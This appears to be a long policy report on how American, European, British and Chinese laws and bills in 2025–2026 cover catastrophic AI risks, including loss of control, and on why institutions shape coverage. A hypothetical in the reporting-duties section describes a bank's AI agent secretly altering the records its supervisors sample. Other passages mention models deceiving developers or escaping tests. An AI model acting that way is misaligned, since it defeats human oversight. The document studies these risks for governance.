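The order's much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10^23 operations, has had no federal replacement. Training the DNA model Evo 2 took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 22 times that threshold. The order addressed companies, so a non-profit laboratory might have argued that it was exempt. Even so, the order came closer to covering specialised biological models than any of the frontier laws passed since.

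The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept more of the earlier policy's subject matter than its deregulatory tone suggests, though it did not restore the reporting duty. It recommended that the government be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models", and it supported screening of synthetic DNA orders. CSIS concludes that such recommendations continue earlier American policy. The plan also directed officials to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk, so language about present harms was cut more than language about catastrophes.

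The plan also discouraged states from imposing their own duties. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules obstructed its work. A coder who counts mentions would record continuity on biological misuse, cyberattacks and theft of model weights, with a brief mention of control research, while one who counts duties would record no gain on any risk and a threat to states that were about to impose duties.

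### The Digital Omnibus in Europe

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and its amendments were part of the AI Act by July 2026. Critics saw it as a retreat by Europe. It mainly postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties on systems built into regulated products start in August 2028.

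Those duties mostly concern safety in particular uses and fundamental rights. Job applicants, for example, have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against unfair rejection by an algorithm. The Omnibus left Article 55's duties on the most capable models in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. Biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and weight theft therefore remained covered, and the voluntary Code's coverage of concentration of power remained weak.

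### Binding laws passed during the same two years

New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which it later dropped. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The next table compares the duties of developers of frontier models under each regime before and after this period.

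| Regime | Duty on frontier developers, December 2024 | Duty on frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Reporting under Biden's order, covering four risks | None |
| California | None, after the veto of SB 1047 | SB 53, covering four risks, with cyberattacks only in part |
| New York and Illinois | None | The same risks, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU | Adopted but not yet applicable | Article 55, enforceable since August 2026 |
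| UK | None | None |

Coverage fell in one regime and rose in four. The new American laws are also stricter than the order Trump revoked, because they carry fines and require large developers to follow a published framework.

Legislators did give up some stronger ideas. According to CSIS, California's senators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York's senators dropped a similar clause after fierce opposition. OpenAI had publicly argued for licensing frontier models in 2023, but none of the three states required licenses. CSIS finds that the bills that succeeded were those closest to what companies already did.

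### Congress turns to catastrophic risk

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill on 4 June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws, and that Trahan said she joined because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows California's three kinds of dangerous conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike under the state laws, the deaths or damage need not come from a single incident, and an event can require a report before anyone is hurt. But the draft omits the state laws' clause on models that deceive their developers.

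The same sponsors introduced a revised bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the clause on deception and the single-incident condition. It also repairs two gaps in California's law:

- **Assisted cyberattacks.** The clause on weapons covers help with a "cyber weapon", with no condition about human oversight. A model that wrote destructive code for a closely involved gang could therefore count. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so lawyers would argue about ordinary hacking tools.
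- **Theft of weights.** Unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident even if nobody has been injured.

Concentration of power remains outside the bill, which excludes lawful activity of the federal government just as California does.

The bill would go beyond the state laws by letting the government stop a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the procedure, which would start with private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses to check the largest developers:

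1. If a licensed organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The order can restrict development, release or internal use, and expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
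4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. The power extends to internal use, so it would cover a dangerous model that the company never sells. It is unclear whether European law covers such models.

The bill's ordinary standard is more permissive. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so it would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computation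 until Congress acted again.

The main political objection is to preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, replacing the three-year suspension in the June draft. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the draft over preemption. If the revised bill passed unchanged, it would cover the named risks at least as much as California does now, and assisted hacking and stolen weights more, but states could no longer add to the list.

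### The Senate talks and the October proposals

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a different design, based on a duty of care and a power to block models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in court. The Commerce Secretary could also ask for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to a later Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

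The senators publicly named fewer dangers than the House bill did. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, mentioned biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help with biological or nuclear weapons. Neither mentioned loss of control, although agents that had escaped their tests were one reason for the talks. A duty to prevent "catastrophic risks" might still cover loss of control, depending on the definition, which the negotiators had not published.

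The talks then stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz on 29 September as saying that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Stan reported that Cruz had already cancelled a vote planned for before the August recess, with Cruz saying that child safety legislation came first.

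In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. Politico obtained the text, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened casualties or damage on the scale of California's thresholds through a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model.

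The important difference from the House bill is that Anthropic's proposal makes the government argue its case to a judge before the developer has to stop. Under the House bill, the developer has to stop first and can argue afterwards. Waiting for a judge is a poor way to handle a model that is already copying itself. But Anthropic had lost two products overnight in June to an export order issued without a hearing, so it had both a good reason to want a judge involved and a commercial interest in the result.

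Cantwell published her own framework the same month. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks, released the same day as a House Democrat's draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers.

| Proposal in 2026 | Risks named | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | CBRN, unsupervised cyberattacks, loss of control, theft of weights | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
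| FRONTIER Act, July | The same, plus help with cyber weapons | Before House committees since 23 July |
| Senate talks, September | Biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, in Cantwell's statement | No bipartisan agreement by 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | A company's proposal to lawmakers |
| Cantwell's framework, October | "Catastrophic" risks; ? for the full list | A senator's proposal |

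None of these bills is law as of December, so none changes the federal government's levels on the scale. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

President Trump is a further obstacle. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, and promoted a voluntary pact with AI companies instead. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want strong regulation but that any bill has to survive a veto. Londono welcomes the prospect of a veto as pressure towards lighter rules. Anything stricter than the White House accepts would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers,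 so a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed with prison terms of up to 20 years, is very unlikely to pass.

### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in a Downing Street statement that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

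This is the clearest return of the Bletchley themes since 2024, and it puts loss of control first. So far it only proposes principles, so it adds a mention of the risk but no duty. A parliamentary committee requested a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international agreement should come first. The UK's level for loss of control stays at 2 because the institute was already testing for it. Disclosure and independent checks could raise that level only if Britain wrote them into law.

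### What the word "security" did

One plausible reading of the change from safety to security is that it narrowed attention to misuse. Security usually means protection from an adversary, and a misaligned model isn't an adversary in the ordinary sense. An official who asks which enemies could exploit a model will think of hackers and data poisoners before thinking of a flaw in its training.

The American executive branch fits this reading well. Biden's order included loss of control, but CAISI's announced priorities omit it, and the June 2026 executive order measures only the ability to hack. Public statements from the Senate talks follow the same pattern. The focus also narrowed somewhat in Britain, where ministers described the institute mainly in terms of criminals and weapons.

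On the other reading, safety work continued under the name "security", which politicians were willing to fund. The best evidence is that the British institute's work on control and alignment grew after it was renamed. The House draft of June 2026 also supports this reading. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the $10 million that Congress set aside for the old Safety Institute in 2024, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Nobody can observe what either institute would have received under its old name, so the claim that renaming saved their budgets is a guess.

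Work on weapons and hacking would be expected to continue whether or not the renamings narrowed governments' work, so the useful test is whether loss of control was still covered after each one. By this test, the American executive narrowed its work but the British institute did not. The House bills did not follow the narrower approach either, since alarm over a hacking model helped to produce a text that covers models evading control.

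The June draft shows how a security mandate might cover misalignment without using the word. It would make interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, part of CAISI's purpose. It defines interpretability to include finding the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior", which is close to a description of misalignment research.

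## Whether older institutions explain which risks are covered

The House draft of June 2026 would put the study of deceptive models inside a standards agency that dates from 1901. Governments often give a new subject to an old body, and this habit could explain which AI dangers their regimes cover. The explanation, called institutional inheritance, has four steps:

1. An agency already has staff, legal powers and a definition of the harm it exists to prevent.
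2. A new technology alarms the public, and ministers want a quick response. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) notes that governments often turn to existing institutions and legal texts at such moments because building new ones takes longer.
3. The agency treats the technology as a new way of causing the harm it already knows, and extends its rules.
4. Nobody has the job of proposing rules for a danger outside every agency's definition, so the regime omits it.

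A financial supervisor asked about AI will think of fraud, and a data protection authority will think of leaked records. Before 2023, hardly any official anywhere was responsible for the risk of software resisting being switched off.

### Why governments keep using the agencies they have

Political scientists call this kind of persistence path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes another more likely, because changing direction becomes harder.

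Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance that the first four draws are all red is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

A fair coin would land heads four times in a row only one time in sixteen. Red starts with no advantage, but an early accident gives it one.

Pierson borrows four causes of this effect from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four apply to a data protection authority that takes on AI. The authority has already paid the set-up costs of hiring lawyers and inspectors. Its staff have learned from earlier cases. Companies have built compliance departments around its forms, so a second regulator would mean extra work for them. People also bring their AI questions to the authority because they expect it to lead on AI. Pierson adds that bad arrangements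 last longer in politics than in markets because agencies seldom have competitors, politicians focus on the short term, and most constitutions make existing law hard to change.

Path dependence explains why arrangements last better than it explains how they begin. In the urn model, the first draw is random, so we can't use path dependence alone to predict which agency will be given responsibility for AI first. Most AI rules are also only about three years old, too new to show that a government is stuck with them.

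Old rules can still change without anyone repealing them. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways this happens in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Which one is likely depends on whether opponents can veto change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules.

| Type of change | What happens | Most likely when | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Legislators or officials add new rules to old ones | Strong vetoes, little discretion | India's computer emergency team adds AI-assisted exploitation to its list of reportable events |
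| Conversion | Officials use an old rule for a new purpose | Weak vetoes, much discretion | The US Commerce Department applies export law to models that customers use online |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while the world changes around it | Strong vetoes, much discretion | A duty to report data breaches misses a new kind of model failure |
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Weak vetoes, little discretion | No clear case in the regimes compared here |

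Layering and drift fit the inheritance explanation best, because both leave the old definition of harm in place. Conversion fits less well, because it shows that an agency's reach can change after its founding. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress deliberately made the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak in 1964, but its officials and civil rights groups then brought court cases that made a weak rule very strong.

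### What the count of public bodies shows

If inheritance is right, most bodies that govern AI should be older than the task, and the older ones should hold most of the legal powers. Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 public bodies in their twenty jurisdictions:

- 31 exist specifically for AI;
- 84 are older and have since received a formal AI mandate;
- 29 are older and deal with AI without any formal mandate.

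Of the 144 institutions, 113 (78%) existed before they became responsible for AI risks. Fifty-three of the 144 are ministries or departments, and 33 regulate a single sector.

On its own, this percentage proves little. Nearly all public bodies are older than AI policy, and a count taken a few years after any new policy subject appeared would also find mostly older bodies. If a country founded one AI institute and nine existing ministries each published some guidance, 90% of the bodies counted would be old even if the institute did all the serious work.

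The distribution of powers is better evidence. Only four of the 31 new AI bodies (13%) can enforce anything, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. About 48% of all 144 bodies, or roughly 69, have enforcement powers, so about 65 of the 113 older bodies (58%) must have them. Governments seem willing to create AI bodies but reluctant to give them powers, and a risk that only a new body handles will usually lack an enforcer.

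### Where the new rules attach

Older institutions are also likely to affect the content of the rules. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were most common where criminal law, online safety law or a similar tradition already provided a way to introduce them, and least common where no such law existed. They say their data are consistent with older institutions having caused the wider pattern of AI governance, but they don't claim to have shown this and offer it as a hypothesis for comparative research or fieldwork.

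A quarter of the recorded provisions, 97 of 382, are in instruments that govern a single sector. Finance has the most with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. Elections, the courts, children's safety, health, cybersecurity and market competition make up the rest. Each of these sectors had its own officials long before general-purpose AI, but none of those officials is responsible for models that escape human control.

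The older law also influences the form a ban takes. Product-safety law usually permits an activity under conditions, and 90% of the EU's AI prohibitions are conditional. Criminal law forbids an activity outright and relies on complaints and police work to find offenders. Of the 39 absolute bans in the study, 27 include no way of detecting a breach.

Rules built on older laws tend to bind whoever those laws already bound. Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions fall on companies that provide AI models. Only four call for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments in the whole study never define general-purpose AI. They don't need to, since a financial supervisor's rules, for example, apply to a bank whatever model it uses.

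One advantage of relying on older institutions is that banks have reason to follow recommendations from a body with enforcement powers, even without a new statute. Such recommendations count as "enforceable soft law" in the study, and 15 of the 55 provisions of this kind come from four guidance documents for the financial sector, from the UAE, South Korea, the UK and Israel.

### When a borrowed reporting duty misses the failure

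Some governments have companies report AI incidents through a channel that another law created. Schwab and colleagues found eight such arrangements, which come from laws on financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, and online safety. The original law still determines which events must be reported.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to review loan applications. The agent learns that its supervisors check only a sample of its decisions and starts altering the records they draw the sample from. Staff discover this after a month.

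| Existing duty | What triggers it | Does the bank report? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Someone gains access to personal data without permission | No, if the agent had permission to use the records |
| Operational resilience | A service fails | No, the service kept running |
| Money laundering | A suspicious transaction | No, the loans were ordinary |

The bank has seen a clear warning sign of loss of control and might not have to tell anyone. A stricter reading of data protection law might treat the altered records as a breach of their integrity, depending on whether they contained personal data and how the law defined a breach. If the agent had crashed instead, the bank might have had to report a service failure, although a crash is much weaker evidence about whether people can control the model.

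A similar gap appears in medicine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes MedScan AI, a diagnostic tool in a health centre in the Indian state of Karnataka that can order further tests without asking a human. The tool complies with India's rules on medical devices, health research and personal data, as far as they apply to it, but none of them governs its actions as an agent. The device regulator checks the product and the data regulator checks how it handles records, but neither oversees its decisions to order tests.

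Governments can adapt a reporting trigger borrowed from older rules. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Schwab and colleagues list Israel and India as the two exceptions to the usual pattern. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial companies looks like a third, because it uses the old financial reporting system but its trigger is any AI incident that may grow into a systemic risk.

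Older reporting channels can also be better than new ones. Some financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, which no AI-specific instrument in the study requires. If ten banks each reported altered records, a regulator might discover that they all used the same model. But this would work only if the rules made altered records a trigger for reporting.

### Four origins compared

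**The EU** built its AI Act on product-safety law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that model, a manufacturer follows technical standards to check a product before selling it, and market authorities supervise. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act still regulates models and systems as separate technical objects, and assumes that someone can identify the risks of each and assign them to a particular company. This fits agents poorly, since an agent's behaviour after release may depend on the developer, the customer and the tools they connect. Product law probably also explains the dispute over agents that escaped from tests. Most of its duties begin when a product goes on the market, which makes sense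 for a toaster because an unsold one endangers few people, but an AI agent can attack strangers' computers before it is released.

But the EU's history is also evidence against the idea that older institutions explain which risks are covered. Product-safety law had no category for loss of control, yet the EU added a chapter on systemic risk, and the experts who drafted the Code named loss of control in it. The EU gave the work to a new body with strong powers, the AI Office, after the concern had already arisen.

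**The United States** had two relevant agencies inside its Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology develops measurements and voluntary standards, and Congress told it in a 2020 law to produce a voluntary framework for AI risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports and can issue binding orders. The federal government's present powers follow this division closely, with voluntary tests of models and binding export orders. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a revision of the institute's framework could add rules on delegating tasks to agents, but the framework would still be voluntary.

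Older institutions can't explain why US coverage of AI risks changed, because the same agencies were in place when President Biden's 2023 order covered evasion of human control and when President Trump revoked that order. The June 2026 executive order does fit the idea that coverage follows the expertise of existing institutions. It measures only hacking ability, and the National Security Agency, which has long experience of hacking, decides which models it covers.

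**China** gave the lead to the Cyberspace Administration, which already regulated what people could publish online. Its binding rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2022, then synthetic media and generative AI in 2023. The generative AI rules require security assessments from public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They don't cover a model that a company tests only in its own laboratory, which reflects a content regulator's view that harm begins when the public sees something.

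But the safety framework that a standards committee wrote under the same regulator's guidance discusses weapons, deceptive models and escapes from tests. The regulator's history may therefore be a better explanation of which risks have binding rules in China than of which risks officials write about.

**The United Kingdom** set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a new body, which left it free to study loss of control, a danger that no older British regulator was responsible for. Schwab and colleagues point out that the institute has no statutory mandate. Older bodies, namely the communications regulator, the police and the courts, still enforce the UK's binding provisions on online safety and crime.

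### Weapons and loss of control don't fit

Only one of the study's 127 prohibitions concerns biological or chemical weapons. If AI rules grew out of older institutions, these weapons should be the easiest risk to cover, because states already have treaties, inspectors, export licences and criminal offences for them, and many officials could have extended those rules to AI.

The usual reply is that older law makes a new clause unnecessary. That may well be true, but if the theory uses strong institutions to explain both why a country has AI rules on fraud and why it has none on weapons, it would be consistent with any result.

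To predict when legislators will add a new clause, the theory needs a further condition, possibly whether the old offence depends on the method. Laws against biological weapons apply whatever tools the builder used, so they need no amendment. A law on sexual images may refer to photographs of real people, in which case legislators have to extend it to synthetic ones. Hacking also fits this pattern, since computer-crime law applies to any tool and Schwab and colleagues found no AI prohibition on offensive cyber capability.

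The condition is plausible, but it was proposed after the data were examined, so it needs testing on new data. It also explains only bans on what people do. Weapons law rarely requires AI developers to test their models, although the older agencies could have asked for such a requirement. Some may have done so in the defence and security documents that the study excluded.

Loss of control is the opposite case, and it is stronger evidence against the idea that coverage is inherited from older institutions. No older agency, treaty or offence dealt with it, so if that idea were right, it would be missing from the law. Instead, three American state laws, the European Code and the Chinese framework all cover it. California's law is the clearest evidence because it is binding and came first, whereas the other two states copied it and the European and Chinese texts are voluntary.

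A weaker version of the theory seems to hold, in which existing institutions influenced who receives incident reports and copying influenced which dangers the laws list. The three American states send reports to different existing bodies, with emergency agencies receiving them in California and Illinois and the financial regulator in New York, yet their lists of dangers are almost the same. If the receiving agency determined which risks a law covered, New York's list should look more like a financial regulator's.

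Older institutions explain how concentration of power is covered better than they explain the coverage of any of the other four risks. The UK's competition authority looked for market power, a harm it already had a duty to prevent, and no comparable agency had the job of preventing a political takeover.

### How to separate inheritance from coincidence

Drafting records would be the most direct evidence of whether older institutions explain which risks a law covers. If they do, an agency's comments should predate the relevant clause, or the clause should reuse a definition from that agency's older statute. Records showing that legislators chose the risk first and then looked for an agency to handle it would count against the explanation. Researchers should also read abandoned drafts, because the final law won't show which risks an agency removed for lack of jurisdiction.

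Interviews can help where the records are secret, though officials may make their motives sound better than they were. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada prefers sector-specific rules because it prioritises commercialising AI. This is an alternative to the explanation that Canada inherited its approach from older institutions, and researchers couldn't have found it in the legal texts alone.

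Comparing countries would show whether the pattern is general. A researcher could record which agencies each country had in 2020, before the recent AI laws, and check which AI risks its regime covered in 2026. As an invented example, suppose 12 of 20 countries had an agency with powers over a given risk in 2020. If nine of those 12 had an AI rule on that risk in 2026, compared with two of the other eight, the coverage rates would be 75% and 25%.

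Even a gap that large could have another cause. Fear of cyberattacks, for example, could lead a country to set up a strong cyber agency and later pass a strict AI law. Comparing different risks within the same country would rule out differences in national wealth and general attitudes to regulation, but not a country's special concern about one danger. Changes over time would be better evidence, for instance if a government gave an existing agency new powers for reasons unrelated to AI and that agency later wrote AI rules on a harm it already handled.

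Weapons laws are a poor test of the theory because the treaties require nearly every country to have them, which leaves few countries without them for comparison. Financial supervision, online safety and competition law vary more in strength between countries, so they would make a better test, although they are further from the catastrophic risks the theory is supposed to explain.

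## Other explanations for the pattern

The influence of older institutions can't explain why loss of control entered the European Code and three American laws within about a year. Other explanations focus on what evaluators can measure, what companies wanted, how law assigns blame, and what experts and politicians feared most. Each has to account for how AI rules treat different risks. The rules name weapons and loss of control about equally often and cyberattacks more often, and they require developers to protect model weights. They contain little about misalignment as a cause and hardly mention concentration of power.

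### What evaluators can measure

Laws may cover misuse because evaluators know how to test for it. An enforceable rule needs something officials can check. For misuse, researchers can observe whether a volunteer with a chatbot manages to grow cells, or whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and they agree on what counts as success. A test for misalignment has to establish what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and a model that detects the test may behave well only until the test ends.

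*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) match the abilities and tendencies that the EU Code lists as sources of risk. The researchers chose five benchmarks with some bearing on safety from those that five large developers had publicly reported, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts. The six sets contained 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with kappas of 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so the researchers used it to label all the questions.

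| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as fact | over 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | about 800 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| CBRN ability | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros seem to support the measurement explanation. Even the 800 questions on misalignment are weak tests, because most come from philosophy exams and test what a model knows about ethical theories rather than how it behaves. But only 48 questions, about one in 4,000, test hacking or weapons. Legislators who followed these benchmarks would have written laws about false statements and bias, and left out biological weapons as well as loss of control.

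The low count for weapons is partly due to which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Their survey of developers lists a biological benchmark from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported, but the researchers didn't include it in the six sets they analysed. They also left out the confidential tests that companies commission from outside evaluators. Their conclusion that public benchmarks alone can't show compliance with the Code doesn't depend on those tests, but their figures don't show what evaluators can measure.

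Tests for loss of control did exist elsewhere, and there are now more. By May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had a benchmark for self-replication, and in 2026 it also tested what models tend to do, such as whether they would sabotage safety research. None of the laws compared here sets a pass mark for any of these tests.

Tests for misuse were not universal either. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

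California is the main counterexample to the measurement explanation. Its law, SB 53, included a model's evasion of control in the definition of catastrophic risk before there was an agreed test for it. The law also covers weapons risk without relying on a measure of it, since it sets no threshold for how much help with weapons a model must provide.

A defender of the explanation could reply that measurement affects what a law requires of companies more than which risks it lists. The EU Code fits this reply, because it requires companies to define risk tiers by a model's capabilities and makes including the model's tendencies optional. Compute thresholds also fit. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that officials regulate compute because they can count it and trace it through supply chains, while intent and context of use are hard to measure. President Biden's 2023 order justified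 its rules by the dangers of weapons and hacking, but applied them based on the number of operations used in training. The paper disputes the idea that danger grows with compute, citing the Ukrainian military's use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Measurement therefore explains the laws' choice of models better than their choice of risks.

### What companies wanted

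The leading companies' safety frameworks already listed risks that legislators could copy. Companies also have a reason to prefer laws about misuse to laws about misalignment, since a law about misalignment implies that their product is faulty, not that someone else misused it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The frameworks concentrated on risk categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions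 instead of safeguards. The scores measure only companies' written commitments, and other evaluators might weight the criteria differently.

One would expect this emphasis in the laws if legislators had copied the frameworks. CSIS shows how ideas could have spread. The same few companies commented on nearly all the texts, and some of the same experts helped write them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, publicly supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

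But shared authorship does not mean industry control, since Bengio supported a bill that much of the industry opposed. The lists may also be similar because they have a common source. Biden's executive order named weapons, hacking and evasion of human control in October 2023, before most of the twelve companies had published a framework.

The history of the bills is better evidence of influence. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told California's legislature that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The company wanted them to drop the planned regulator and let companies decide what their safety plans contained. Under its proposal, before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies published their plans, followed them and described them honestly.

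The bill's author made several of these changes the following month. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the planned regulator and let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the bill could meaningfully help to prevent serious risks, but it still objected to some of the remaining provisions for enforcement before harm occurs.

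The next table compares SB 53 with the June 2024 text of SB 1047, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described before those cuts.

| Matter | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
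| Outside audit | Required from 2028 | Optional |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of weights that has hurt nobody | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks that people direct closely | Covered, if against critical infrastructure | Mostly left out, on the narrow reading |
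| A model evading control | Not a listed harm, though some unrequested autonomous behaviour was reportable | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |

SB 53's duties are much lighter than SB 1047's. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill covered only models for which that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum was at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in 2025 and then removed it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that OpenAI had been complaining about regulation that stifles innovation.

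SB 53 covers less misuse than SB 1047 would have, but more loss of control. Even its rule on biological weapons may be narrower. Calvin explains that the amended SB 1047 counted information as public only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it, so the bill would have covered a model that combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a weapon. SB 53 also excludes public information, but it doesn't specify that an ordinary person must be able to get it.

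New York's RAISE Act went through similar changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but the final text dropped that ban. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, reports that the legislature originally set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The final limits are 90% lower, at $1 million and $3 million.

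The same rewrite added loss of control to the risks the law covers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final duties include managing the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. If companies wanted to keep the laws from covering faulty models, they failed in both states.

Industry influence therefore explains the strictness of the American duties well, but it is a weak explanation of which dangers they name. Illinois is an exception on strictness, because it kept compulsory audits. But industry may have shaped the list of risks in two ways. In its July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to remove a catch-all clause on comparable "grave harms", and SB 53 has only a closed list. Anthropic also asked them to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, though a state's reluctance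 to bind governments could also explain that exclusion.

Companies also influence how strict SB 53 is after enactment, because the Act penalises a company for breaking its own framework, and vaguely worded commitments are very hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

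### How law assigns blame

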